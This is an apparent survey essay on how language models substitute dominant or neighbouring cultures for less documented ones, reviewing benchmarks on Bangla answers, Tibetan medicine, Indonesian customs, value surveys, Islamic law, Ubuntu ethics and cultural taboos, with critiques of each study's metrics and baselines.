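The sums run over the 492 local and contested questions. *K* is 1 if the model lacked the knowledge to answer, *A* is 1 if it abstained, and *D* is 1 if the answer follows a globally dominant narrative. Suppose a judge finds a knowledge gap in 200 answers. A rate of 0.430 then means that 86 of them follow a dominant narrative. The rate excludes the other 292 answers.

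The definition is useful because it focuses on what a model does when it doesn't know. But it depends on getting *K* right, and there are four reasons to doubt the judgments behind it. According to the formula's description, experts decide whether the model lacks the knowledge, but an LLM judge did so for most of the results. The printed instructions give the judge the question and the model's response, with no reference answer or passage, although according to the main text judges saw the evidence where applicable. The instructions also list "global substitution" as a sign of a knowledge gap, so an answer that looks like a substitution tends to count in the denominator as well as the numerator. Finally, the judge is told to set *K* to 0 for a proper abstention, which removes it from the calculation, so a model gets no credit for admitting ignorance.

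*D* is also broader than substitution as defined here. It covers generic explanations and made-up names, such as the paper's example "Jugihat Gamcha". An unknown share of the "substitutions" in the table must therefore be generic explanations or made-up names.

The share of English answers judged to have a knowledge gap rose with the passage for all nine models under both judges. For GPT-5.4, under the GPT judge, it rose from 43.5% to 51.9%. The rise can't mean that the models knew less, because the passage gave them the answer. Part of it may come from questions the models had previously declined to answer, since abstentions were excluded and became rarer with the passage. This could account for nearly all of the rise for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose abstentions fell from 7.3% to 1.1% while its gaps rose from 44.6% to 51.3%, but not for GPT-5.4, whose abstentions fell by only about two points.

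The judge may be the problem. It can't see the passage, so if the name "Buti gamcha" isn't in its training data, it could easily treat the name as an invention. Another of the paper's measures, which compares the viewpoints in an answer with those in the reference statement, supports this suspicion. That measure improved for all nine models when they had the passage, while the judge's measure, which uses no reference, got worse. A count of correct answers would help to settle the matter, but it isn't among the paper's five measures.

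A larger denominator alone would have lowered the rate, so the GPT judge must also have labelled more answers as dominant. It did so for all nine models in English. The Mistral judge did so for four models and labelled fewer answers as dominant for the other five, so the finding that evidence makes substitution worse in English is weak.

The effect of language holds up better, because it doesn't depend on *K*. Across all answers the models gave from memory, the GPT judge found a dominant narrative in 30.8% of GPT-5.4's Bangla answers and 49.7% of its English ones. For the other eight models, the difference was about 30 to 40 percentage points. The Mistral judge found differences of 11 to 39 points. The judges agreed less about sources of authority. The Mistral judge classified 40.7% of GPT-5.4's English explanations as relying on institutions such as governments and universities, compared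 with 22.4% of its Bangla ones, but the GPT judge found almost no difference.

Even so, no person graded the English answers. An LLM judge might find an answer more "global" simply because it is in English.

A native Bengali speaker did grade the Bangla answers that two models gave from memory. The results seem to contradict each other.

| Measure and model | GPT judge | Mistral judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
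| Substitution rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.322 | 0.567 | 0.632 |
| Substitution rate, GPT-5.4 | 0.213 | 0.522 | 0.745 |
| Dominant narrative in all answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.402 | 0.490 | 0.214 |
| Dominant narrative in all answers, GPT-5.4 | 0.308 | 0.457 | 0.276 |

The human grader reported the highest substitution rates but found the fewest dominant narratives overall. The grader's figures for knowledge gaps explain how. For GPT-5.4 the grader found a gap in 37.1% of answers, and

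0.371 × 0.745 ≈ 0.276

which is exactly the overall figure. The same calculation works for Claude. It appears that the human saw a dominant narrative only where the model lacked the knowledge, while the LLM judges also saw many in answers that they considered well informed. Hasan and colleagues take the higher substitution rates as a sign that LLM judges miss cultural failures. The lower half of the table suggests that they also find failures where a Bengali reader sees none.

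The human grader's overall figures are the easiest to interpret. When asked in Bangla, Claude and GPT-5.4 replaced the local account with a more dominant one in roughly a fifth to a quarter of their answers. The human grader ranked Claude above GPT-5.4, while both LLM judges ranked GPT-5.4 higher. The human ranking is uncertain because it comes from only one person.

Under the GPT judge, seven of the nine models had a lower rate in English on rare items than on frequent ones, which is not what we would expect if substitution simply followed from rarity. One possible reason is that an obscure craft or rite has no famous counterpart to take its place, so a model is more likely to make something up. The rate can't confirm this because it doesn't separate inventions from substitutions.

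### Tibetan medicine

A test can show that a model substituted another culture's answer only if it establishes where the wrong answer came from, and many tests don't. In *MSQA* (2026), a set of short factual questions that native speakers wrote in many languages, 47.3% of wrong answers misidentified a cultural practice, belief or symbol, but the analysis doesn't record which culture the models drew on instead. Uzor and colleagues avoided this problem in their Igbo test by giving each wrong option a known type.

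Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TreeProbe*, apply the same idea to Tibetan medicine. This tradition explains illness by the state of three humours, called *rlung*, *tripa* and *beken*, and has its own classic text, the *Four Tantras*. It has two much better-documented rivals, biomedicine and traditional Chinese medicine. Each of the 3,289 multiple-choice questions has four options:

- the correct answer according to Tibetan medicine
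- a wrong answer in Tibetan medical terms
- an answer from Chinese medicine that is wrong in Tibetan medicine
- an answer from biomedicine that is wrong in Tibetan medicine

The last two options came from practising doctors. A Tibetan medicine expert rewrote each question in Chinese as a neutral description of a patient, without Tibetan terms. Three doctors of Chinese medicine and three biomedical doctors then gave the answer they thought most likely, without seeing the correct one. Annotators translated these answers into Tibetan. A question stayed in the test only if at least four of five experts agreed on it.

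Six models took the test without examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest average accuracy, 40.6%, and Qwen3.5 had the highest, 60.6%. Guessing would give 25%. Accuracy varied widely between tasks. GPT-5.4 got 91% of questions about lifestyle advice right but only 31% of those that asked for a diagnosis. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 16% on diet, well below guessing, so something about the wrong options must have led it to choose them.

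Zhang and colleagues measure that attraction with a drift score:

drift = ln [(*N*<sub>C</sub> + *N*<sub>B</sub> + 0.5) / (*N*<sub>T</sub> + 0.5)]

Here *N*<sub>C</sub>, *N*<sub>B</sub> and *N*<sub>T</sub> are the numbers of times a model chose the Chinese, biomedical and wrong Tibetan options. The paper treats any score above zero as drift towards an outside system. Every model scored above 0.48, and the paper concludes that errors consistently show this drift.

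Zero is the wrong baseline. Two of the three wrong options come from outside Tibetan medicine, so a model that picks among them at random will choose an outside one twice as often as the Tibetan one, and its score will be ln 2, or about 0.69. A score of 0.48 means that 62% of errors went to outside systems, slightly fewer than the 67% expected from random picking. The highest score, 0.91 for Claude, corresponds to 71%. Claude made roughly 1,940 errors, so that is about 90 more outside choices than random picking would produce. This is too many to be a fluke but hardly a wholesale switch to another system. (All this assumes natural logarithms, which are usual for such scores. With base-10 logarithms, random picking would give 0.30, and every model would exceed it.)

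The scores show that models fail to use an obvious clue. Anyone who recognised which options used Tibetan medical terms could rule out the other two and so get a strongly negative score, even without knowing the right answer.

A second score compares the two outside systems with each other, and here zero is the right baseline. GLM-4.7 leaned most clearly towards Chinese medicine, which accounted for about 63% of its outside choices. DeepSeek and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite leaned the same way, Claude and GPT-5.4 leaned towards biomedicine, and Qwen3.5 was close to neutral. The split only partly follows the developers' nationality. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that Chinese and Tibetan medicine share so much vocabulary that a Chinese answer often looks right, which would explain Gemini's leaning.

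### Controlled tests of drift

Two further experiments provide stronger evidence. Both use only treatment questions that a model had already answered correctly and for which experts in all three systems agreed that comparable treatments exist.

In the first experiment, the options were three correct treatments for the same disease, one from each system. The question was clearly about Tibetan medicine, so Zhang and colleagues expected the models to choose the Tibetan treatment almost every time. Four models chose it in 72% to 85% of cases, Claude in 58% and DeepSeek in 50%. When DeepSeek was also given a worked example, its rate fell to 44%.

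The expectation of nearly 100% is too high, because some of the earlier correct answers were lucky guesses. DeepSeek answered about 44% of the treatment questions correctly, but the correction for guessing used in the Igbo test suggests that it knew only about 25% of the answers. On that estimate, roughly 42% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. A new guess among three options falls outside Tibetan medicine two times out of three, so luck alone would lead DeepSeek to choose an outside option about 28% of the time. It did so 50% of the time. For Claude, the estimate is 29% and the actual figure is 42%. For the other four models, the estimates range from 9% to 18% and the actual figures from 15% to 28%. Luck therefore explains a good part of the departures but apparently not all of them. These estimates are rough, since they assume that the selected questions were typical of all the treatment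 questions.

In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the correct treatment from each model's preferred outside system with an incorrect one. Five of the six models mostly avoided it. GPT-5.4 chose the incorrect biomedical treatment 5.8% of the time and Claude 10.8%, while Gemini, GLM and Qwen chose the incorrect Chinese treatment less than 12% of the time. These models had evidently learned enough about the other system to reject an incorrect treatment from it.

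DeepSeek chose the incorrect Chinese treatment 40.5% of the time and the correct Tibetan one only 24%. This is the clearest case of replacement in the study, because the Chinese treatment was wrong in both systems and the model had earlier found the right answer. The result is also odd, because the Tibetan answer should gain when a competing answer gets worse, but DeepSeek's Tibetan choices fell from 50% to 24%. It would be worth repeating the experiment before relying much on that figure.

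### Western, regional or the nearest neighbour

The Minangkabau of West Sumatra, who trace descent through the mother, have a wedding tradition called *bajapuik* in which the bride's family pays the groom's. *No Shortcuts to Culture* (2026), a test of reasoning about Indonesian customs, found that models instead answer that the groom's family pays. GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 identified the right province 96.5% of the time on average, and they identified the signs of a matrilineal society, but they then applied the rule that is more common worldwide. In most of the failures the paper examined, all three models picked the same wrong answer, which suggests that the cause is something common to their training data.

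That answer didn't come from any particular culture, and certainly not a Western one, since few Western families pay for a groom or a bride. The Bengali maths problems in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* are different, because the taka is the currency of one specific neighbour, Bangladesh. That study also measured how much the models' adaptations differed between languages, on a scale where 0 means identical. Sindhi and Urdu were closest, at 0.18. Bengali, Hindi and Punjabi differed from one another by 0.23 to 0.25, and European languages differed from South Asian ones by 0.30 to 0.39. The models evidently have something like a regional template. Much of it is accurate, since Sindhi and Urdu speakers share a great deal, and it causes errors only where neighbours differ.

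Cultural similarity seems to matter more than geographic distance. The Indonesian models were worst at recognising Central Java, at 89%, because they confused it with other Javanese provinces that also have gamelan music, batik and court traditions. They easily recognised Papua, which is surely less documented than Java but resembles few other provinces.

Models' internal representations show signs of the same confusion. In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to describe what each layer of a small model represents while it answers a question. When they asked about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, the descriptions referred to snacks in Japan at layers 10 to 14 and to Korea at layer 18. The final answer, *hotteok*, was Korean. Before reaching the right culture, the models often represented a wider region, a similar culture or one the model tended to default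 to, and they did this more often for less-represented cultures. On a question about school food in Ethiopia, the misattributed cultures included Kenya and Japan. Because the second model is also a language model, it could have introduced some of the references to Japan. Yu and colleagues did find that its descriptions matched the first model's later written reasoning better than descriptions made from unrelated science questions did.

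These results suggest that models usually replace the culture in the question with something similar that the corpus documents well. They can replace Tibetan medicine with Chinese medicine, which looks similar, or with biomedicine, which the corpus covers far more thoroughly. They replace West Bengal with Bangladesh, and the Minangkabau with societies in which the groom's side pays. They give a Western answer when the West is the best-documented example of what the question asks about, as it probably is for the price of a wedding. Their tendency to default to Japan has little to do with resemblance and may have a separate cause in fine-tuning.

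None of these studies varied resemblance and documentation independently, so their relative importance is unknown. Researchers could test this by asking models about one people's customs and offering three wrong answers: a custom from a similar people with little documentation online, one from a similar people with a lot, and one from a distant people with a lot. If models mostly chose the second, their substitutions would be coming mainly from similar, well-documented peoples. If they chose the third nearly as often, resemblance would matter less than these examples suggest.

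### Missing places and old pictures

A model can also leave a culture out or reduce it to a few familiar features. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) call these omission and simplification in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*. To study omission, they stated an interest in museums, art or spirituality and asked models which city to visit. In 280 answers, the models never suggested a city in West, East or Central Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean or most of the Pacific. Southern Europe appeared in 49% of the answers, and Western Europe and East Asia each appeared in 41%.

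Within the regions that the models did recommend, they often favoured one city. London was the only city they recommended in Northern Europe, and Paris made up 94% of recommendations for Western Europe. Varanasi made up 68% of those for South Asia, a region the models suggested mainly to travellers interested in spirituality. They recommended African cities, if at all, mostly to people who wanted "authentic places".

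These are defaults, so no single answer is wrong. Paris is a sensible suggestion for someone who likes museums. Any harm would build up over many travellers, and the study has no benchmark, such as human travel agents' advice, to show how much more concentrated the models' suggestions are.

To study simplification, Qadri and colleagues had a model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and crowdworkers marked the themes in each. Only two of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture most often were in Africa or Asia, compared with nine of the ten whose descriptions mentioned it least. Descriptions of African cities were more likely to discuss the economy than descriptions of cities on any other continent. The researchers connect this to Western media's long habit of associating Europe with culture and Africa with development problems.

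This study doesn't measure how often models describe a people's past as if it were the present, but some of its examples show the problem. In one description of Mogadishu, al-Shabaab is fighting the Transitional Federal Government, which ceased to exist in 2012. Another example gives Luanda a population of about 670,000, a figure the city passed decades ago. Such statements were once true of the right city, so a test that looks only for foreign content would miss them. They are probably more common for places that get little new coverage, where old pages make up more of the corpus. This is a guess, because the study's examples were chosen to illustrate themes and can't be used to estimate rates.

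Naming a culture can also lead a model to exaggerate it. *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?* (Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi, 2026) compared how people and eight open models adapt dishes from one country to another. In the title example, the human versions combined Moroccan and Jamaican ingredients, while the model's version used mostly Jamaican ones and kept very little of the couscous recipe. People's adaptations tend to depart further from the original recipe as the two cultures get further apart, but the models' adaptations didn't follow this pattern on most of the study's measures. Carichon and colleagues conclude that the models don't produce culturally representative adaptations. A check for foreign ingredients would miss the problem in the couscous recipe, because everything in it looks Jamaican.

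Test designers can also treat an older form of a culture as the current one. In the Tibetan medicine test, an answer is correct if the *Four Tantras*, a centuries-old text, supports it. Some Tibetan doctors today also use biomedical tests and drugs. A model that described what such a doctor does could lose marks for drifting towards biomedicine, although a patient in Lhasa might find its answer more accurate than the official one.

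## Moral traditions with little written record

Answers to moral questions are usually harder to check than facts such as the Jugihati weavers' name for their towel, Buti gamcha. Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, gave eight models a dilemma about Onyx, who has the chance to study abroad but plays a crucial role in a local project that benefits many people. People who share a moral tradition can disagree about whether Onyx should go, so nobody can mark the replies against a single correct answer.

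Some traditions have formal schools that disagree. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) describes how schools of Islamic law apply different methods to the same texts and reach different but legitimate rulings. A model may give one school's ruling accurately and still mislead the user by calling it the Islamic view.

A model can describe a tradition, reason within it or judge by it, and substitution takes a different form in each case.

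| Task | Example | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Describing | "What would elders here say about Onyx's choice?" | The model attributes another tradition's view to them |
| Reasoning within | "Work out what our tradition implies for Onyx." | The model uses the tradition's vocabulary but another tradition's premises |
| Judging by | "By our standards, would it be wrong to leave?" | The model applies another tradition's standards |

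If the user asks only whether Onyx should go, the model has to judge by some standard, and whichever it uses is a default rather than a substitute for another standard.

A marker who checks only whether the verdict is right can easily miss substituted reasoning. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises a talk by the philosopher Thaddeus Metz on Ubuntu, a moral tradition of southern Africa. On Metz's reading, someone who can rescue either their mother or a stranger should rescue their mother because of their long-standing communal tie with her. A utilitarian might also choose the mother, but because her death would cause more grief.

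### Placing a model on the cultural map

Most evidence on models' values comes from surveys written for people. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family, work and politics since the 1980s. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used it to draw a map whose axes run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the map's ten indicators: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, an index of political priorities and an index of personal autonomy.

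To place a model on the map, researchers ask it the same ten questions and process its answers in the same way as the countries' averages. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, use

*x* = 1.81 × PC<sub>1</sub> + 0.38 and *y* = 1.61 × PC<sub>2</sub> − 0.01

where PC<sub>1</sub> and PC<sub>2</sub> are the two weighted sums of the standardised answers that best capture the differences between countries. A higher *x* means more self-expression, and a higher *y* means more secular-rational values. The distance between a model *m* and a country *c* is then

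*d* = √[(*x<sub>m</sub>* − *x<sub>c</sub>*)² + (*y<sub>m</sub>* − *y<sub>c</sub>*)²]

The best-known study of this kind, by Tao and colleagues in 2024, placed five GPT models on a map of 107 countries, all of them near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Those models are now obsolete, but Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise with twelve models, including four from China. The ten they could place were all on the self-expression side. On the other axis, six were on the secular side and four on the traditional side. Several Latin American countries also lie on the self-expression side, so "Western" is too specific a term for what the models have in common.

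### An American default

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, used a different survey, which the social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed. Its 24 questions, many of them about working life, give scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Luther and Brown had each of eight models answer it 50 times and added up the differences from a country's scores:

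distance = Σ |*m<sub>k</sub>* − *c<sub>k</sub>*|

where *m<sub>k</sub>* and *c<sub>k</sub>* are the model's and the country's scores on dimension *k*.

When no culture was named, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. Their distances from it ranged from 52 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 114 for Claude Opus 4, or about 9 to 19 points per dimension. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran, at 68 and 89, and Mistral Large wasn't close to any country. The two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were more than 40 points per dimension away from China.

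The study compared the models with only six countries: China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. "American" therefore means closer to the United States than to the other five, and including Canada or Australia might have changed the result. The scoring also adds a constant to each dimension to centre the scores on 50. If the researchers set these constants using the models' scores, a model's distance from a country depends partly on which other models they included.

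*Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models consistently prioritized individualistic values such as "Autonomy", while Chinese models prioritized relational ones such as "Harmony". It attributes this difference to both pretraining and human feedback. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the DeepSeek scores, because a model could rank harmony highly and still answer questions about bosses and free time much as Americans do. Chinese models can therefore appear to have American or Chinese values, depending on the test.

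### Naming a culture in the prompt

Luther and Brown also told the models which country's culture to represent. Seven of the eight moved closer to the requested countries overall, while Llama 3.1 moved 27% further away. Across all models, the distance fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States. It rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. When told to represent France, every model ended up closer to the United States than to France, by an average of 72 points. The models may use a general Western template for France, but the study can't establish that.

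The way the prompt names a country also affects the answers. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey for 13 combinations of country and language. They told the model where the user was from, asked it to answer as a person from that country, or asked it to predict how such a person would answer. The table shows how much closer each approach brought the answers to the survey results, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with asking in English without naming a country. A negative number means the answers moved further away.

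| Model | Local language only | User's country | Role-play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for three of the four models, so these models evidently describe a population's views better than they adopt them. Translating the question helped little and sometimes made the results worse. The gains were largest for religion, gender roles and work, and small for trust in institutions and for democracy.

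In the best result, GPT-5.4's average gap fell only from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining gap reflects disagreement among the people surveyed and not an error by the model, because a model that gives one answer cannot match a population that disagrees. If 62% of people choose "yes" and 38% choose "no", a model that answers "yes" still has a gap of 0.38.

A similar problem affects one of the worst results for cultural prompting. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) asked five models to answer as people from 15 countries. On average, the distance between the models' answers and people's answers was 6.14 times the distance between different countries' answers. With software-optimised prompts, the ratio was 1.94. National averages tend to lie close together because they smooth out individual differences, so a typical individual from one of these countries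 might also have looked like an outlier.

*Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a thesis on eight models and eight countries, found that models that moved closer to a country did not always move in the right direction. A model could, for example, get closer to Japan overall by moving a long way towards it on one axis and slightly away from it on the other.

### From survey scores to "Western values"

The claim that a model holds Western values needs more than a position on a map. It rests on at least five premises:

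- The model gives much the same answers when researchers reword the questions.
- The questions represent its values in general.
- A country's average represents a moral tradition.
- The surveys cover the traditions of interest.
- The model's survey answers match its behaviour elsewhere.

Khan and colleagues gave language models 180 opinion questions, changing only the order of the options or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also re-examined a finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. GPT-4o showed such preferences when it had to choose, but when it was given a neutral option, it chose that in every comparison. The result therefore depended heavily on the format, but this doesn't prove that GPT-4o has no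 preference, because post-training may simply favour neutral answers.

Nguyen and Ahmad asked their ten questions in 30 versions, with neutral, friendly and combative instructions. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (*σ*<sub>seed</sub> + *σ*<sub>prompt</sub>) / *σ*<sub>culture</sub>

Here *σ*<sub>seed</sub> is the variation when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly, *σ*<sub>prompt</sub> is the variation between versions of the prompt, and *σ*<sub>culture</sub> is the variation between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. A change of tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries.

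The ratio is a good reason to distrust rankings of individual models. It is weaker evidence against the claim that models as a group lean one way, because *σ*<sub>culture</sub> measures differences between models, not between countries. If every model gave nearly the same Western answers, *σ*<sub>culture</sub> would be tiny and the ratio could be high even though the models' shared position was clear. On average, friendly and combative instructions pushed the models further towards self-expression. The direction in which the group leans is therefore more robust to rewording than any model's exact position, at least in English, the only language in the study.

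Khan and colleagues grouped countries by their scores on a few of Hofstede's six dimensions, then checked whether the groups matched those based on all six. When they used only one or two dimensions, the match was hardly better than chance for both models' answers and real survey data. We can therefore learn little about how a model would treat a duty to care for one's grandparents from its answers about petitions and abortion.

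Moral traditions don't always follow national borders. Nigeria's average combines the answers of the Igbo, Yoruba, Hausa and many other peoples, while Islamic ethics extends across dozens of countries. An average of 5 on a ten-point scale may mean that most people hold a moderate view or that two camps hold opposite ones. Grouping countries into civilisations doesn't seem to help. *Clash of Languages* (2026) grouped 16 languages by how models' political answers shifted when the models were prompted in each language, then compared the groups with the political scientist Samuel Huntington's list of civilisations. Across 330 versions of the analysis, the median agreement was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

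Researchers can calculate a model's distance from a people's average survey answers only if that people has been surveyed. The latest completed wave of the World Values Survey covers 66 countries, but a national sample may include few or no members of a small people, and no interviewer has ever questioned the Sentinelese. A model could therefore score well for India or Australia without having learned anything about the ethics of a small people living there. This makes the method least useful for the traditions most likely to be missing from the training corpus.

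The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that models usually favour avoiding harm and weighing consequences. It warns that this doesn't imply stable moral beliefs, since models also change the moral reasons they give to suit the political identity in a prompt. The study of taboos described below found that a model's answers to direct questions can differ greatly from what it does in conversation.

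The evidence supports the narrower claim that models answering such surveys in English usually lean towards self-expression, and that many give answers closer to those of people in the United States than to those of people in a handful of other countries. The cause is uncertain. Tao and colleagues attributed the lean to training data. Nguyen and Ahmad found it in Chinese models too, which training data could still explain, because Chinese developers also train on a great deal of English text.

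### What people say matters

*Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) used people's own answers about what they considered most important in their culture, rather than a survey with fixed questions, where researchers make that choice. The answers came from nine countries, and an AI model sorted them into categories such as food, customs and architecture. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku describe each country in 425 replies per model and compared how often each category came up.

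GPT-4o and Claude matched people's priorities less well the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, while Gemini showed no such trend. All three models gave encyclopedic descriptions that mentioned a bit of everything, and their errors were correlated at about 0.97. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues see this as evidence of a shared bias that makes models neglect deep-seated social and moral priorities.

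The survey gives limited support to that conclusion. Buildings and places made up 45% of what people mentioned, and customs 14%. The category of values, norms, beliefs and morality made up less than 7%. A model that weighted all eleven categories equally would give that category about 9%, overstating its importance.

The correlation is also less striking than it looks, because the researchers calculated each model's errors by subtracting the same survey figures from its results. Three models that weighted the categories equally, apart from independent random variation of about two percentage points, would also have errors that correlated at about 0.97. Longer replies also tend to mention more categories, whereas many people named just one or two things. The study shows that models and people emphasise different things, but it is weaker evidence on whether models misunderstand a people's morals.

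### Tests on named traditions

The most thorough test covers Islamic law. Elmahjub and colleagues wrote 718 questions and tasks from 38 legal texts that span 1,200 years and seven schools. The best of nine models was correct 67.7% of the time and hallucinated 21.3% of the time, while several others were correct less than 35%. Six of the nine accepted false premises in more than 40% of the questions designed to test this, and the worst did so in 86%.

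The models did worst on tasks that required exact knowledge, such as listing the conditions of a contract, where hallucination rates reached 73%. They did better on tasks that experts consider harder, such as applying a ruling to a new case by analogy. Elmahjub and colleagues suggest that models can handle these tasks with general reasoning and wordy answers, which makes them look more competent than they are. If so, open-ended moral questions are a poor test of whether a model knows a tradition.

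Elmahjub and colleagues describe an earlier test in which GPT-4o answered 56% of questions correctly for the Hanafi school of Islamic law and 37% for the Maliki school. The gap may exist because Hanafi material is easier to find online. Both schools have centuries of written scholarship. Models would presumably do worse on a tradition without it, but their performance would also be much harder to test.

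*IPHS 300* (2026), a student poster from Kenyon College, reports a small direct test of how models handle Ubuntu. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 responded to five dilemmas, with and without a mention of Ubuntu. All four reasoned in a Western, individualist way when it was not mentioned. When it was, DeepSeek scored 57 out of 70 on features such as reciprocity and dignity, Claude 56, and GPT and Gemini 32 each. Five dilemmas are too few to rank the models, but the difference suggests that naming a tradition helps some models much more than others.

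Models can also replace a less famous tradition with Ubuntu. A writer in The National (2025) asked a model for specific information about Kenya, and the answer described Kenyan business culture as being about "Ubuntu". The writer thought this was either wrong or badly in need of explanation. Someone checking only for Western content would have missed this.

Direct tests on Confucian, Buddhist and Indigenous ethics are hard to find. *Western, Religious or Spiritual* (2023), an early study, put Buddhism, Hinduism and Taoism into a single "spiritual" category, so it couldn't detect a model substituting one for another. Translating a dilemma doesn't solve the problem, since direct translation strips away its cultural context, as *MET* (2026) points out. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), models often gave different verdicts in different languages but reasoned from largely the same ethical theories.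 Appeals to divine command were rare in every language, at 3% or less. A different verdict in Hindi is therefore not good evidence that the model is using Hindu moral reasoning.

### Ubuntu and Onyx's dilemma

A model that knows Ubuntu only as a slogan might answer the dilemma like this: "Ubuntu teaches that 'I am because we are', so Onyx should put the community first and stay." The quotation is genuine, but the reasoning treats Onyx and the community as rivals, as in a familiar Western debate about the individual and the group. It favors the community, where that debate usually favors the individual.

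Published accounts of Ubuntu provide more guidance. *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) explains that many African communities tie a person's self-worth to what they contribute to their family, community and society. Metz treats harmonious relationships as the aim and includes generosity, hospitality and sympathy among the basic tenets. These tenets apply to how the community treats Onyx as well as to what Onyx owes the community.

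A practitioner would probably first ask whether anyone would suffer if Onyx left or the project would only take longer, whether someone else could learn the work, and whether the studies would help people at home. If a successor is available, holding Onyx back could damage the relationship that the community wants to protect. The community might give its blessing, and Onyx might train the successor, stay in touch and help again later. If the project is a clinic and patients would die without Onyx, the same reasoning favours staying until someone can take over.

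Practitioners may disagree with this reconstruction, and philosophers also disagree about what Ubuntu requires. But researchers could use the comparison to test a model by giving it the dilemma twice, once with a successor available and once with no successor and a clinic at risk. A model relying on the slogan would answer "stay" both times, whereas a practitioner's answer would probably change. Practitioners could then grade the model's reasons and human ones without knowing which were which. Scoring answers for mentions of reciprocity or dignity would be easier, but a model could do well just by using the right words.

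A model can in principle learn Ubuntu's moral reasoning because philosophers, judges and clergy have written about it. But if a tradition appears in the corpus only as a proverb in a travel guide, the model has little else to learn from, and any detailed reasoning it produces must come from somewhere else.

### Taboos that models know and break

In China, giving a man a green hat implies that his wife is unfaithful. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compiles 2,021 such taboos from 77 countries and territories. The researchers asked models about each taboo directly, in yes-or-no questions such as whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat. They also wrote 4,415 "cultural traps", ordinary requests that don't mention the taboo but could lead a careless model to break it. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the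 replies were offensive.

The study tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, from families such as Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. The models fell into 64% to 92% of the traps, depending on the model and language. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, fell into 87% of the English traps.

He and colleagues reported how often models broke or respected the taboos they recognised, but only for a few models, none of them a current leading one. In English, GPT-4o mini recognised the taboo but broke it in 68% of cases, and recognised and respected it in 27%. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the figures were 63% and 29%.

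The 68% probably overstates the gap. The breakdown implies that GPT-4o mini recognised 95% of the taboos, but it answered only 76% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew about 52% of the answers. It fell into 71% of the English traps, so even if it broke every taboo it didn't know (48%), it must also have broken taboos it did know in at least roughly 24% of cases. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from about 24% to 68%.

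Training can narrow this gap. When He and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on good answers to similar traps, its violation rate fell from 67.5% to 22%. But its accuracy on the direct questions also fell, from 75.6% to 69%, because it began to label things as taboo when they weren't. Adding questions based on the World Values Survey to the training data reduced this problem.

All the taboos came from websites, and He and colleagues acknowledge that many cultures with little online documentation are missing. The study therefore shows that models break documented taboos that they have learned. A model would have no knowledge of undocumented taboos, so training it to apply what it has learned would not help.

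### Admitting ignorance on a moral question

A language model can refuse to answer a moral question for reasons other than missing information. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1 8B refused to say how justifiable homosexuality and abortion are under all 30 versions of the questions. Its training data surely contains plenty about both subjects, and it probably learned to avoid them in post-training.

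The gaps a model should admit depend on the task. If a user asks what a people believes and the model has no information, it should say so and not offer a neighbouring people's view as theirs. If its training data covers a tradition's principles but not how members apply them, the model can reason from the principles and make clear that the conclusion is its own. If the data shows that a tradition is divided, the model should name the school or community that holds each view instead of answering "I don't know".

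A model can always judge an action by some standard, even when it has little information about the relevant tradition. If someone asks whether such a tradition would consider it wrong for Onyx to leave, the model can state that it lacks the information to answer and still help with the decision. It might offer its own view, as long as it explains which values that view relies on and doesn't attribute them to the user's community.

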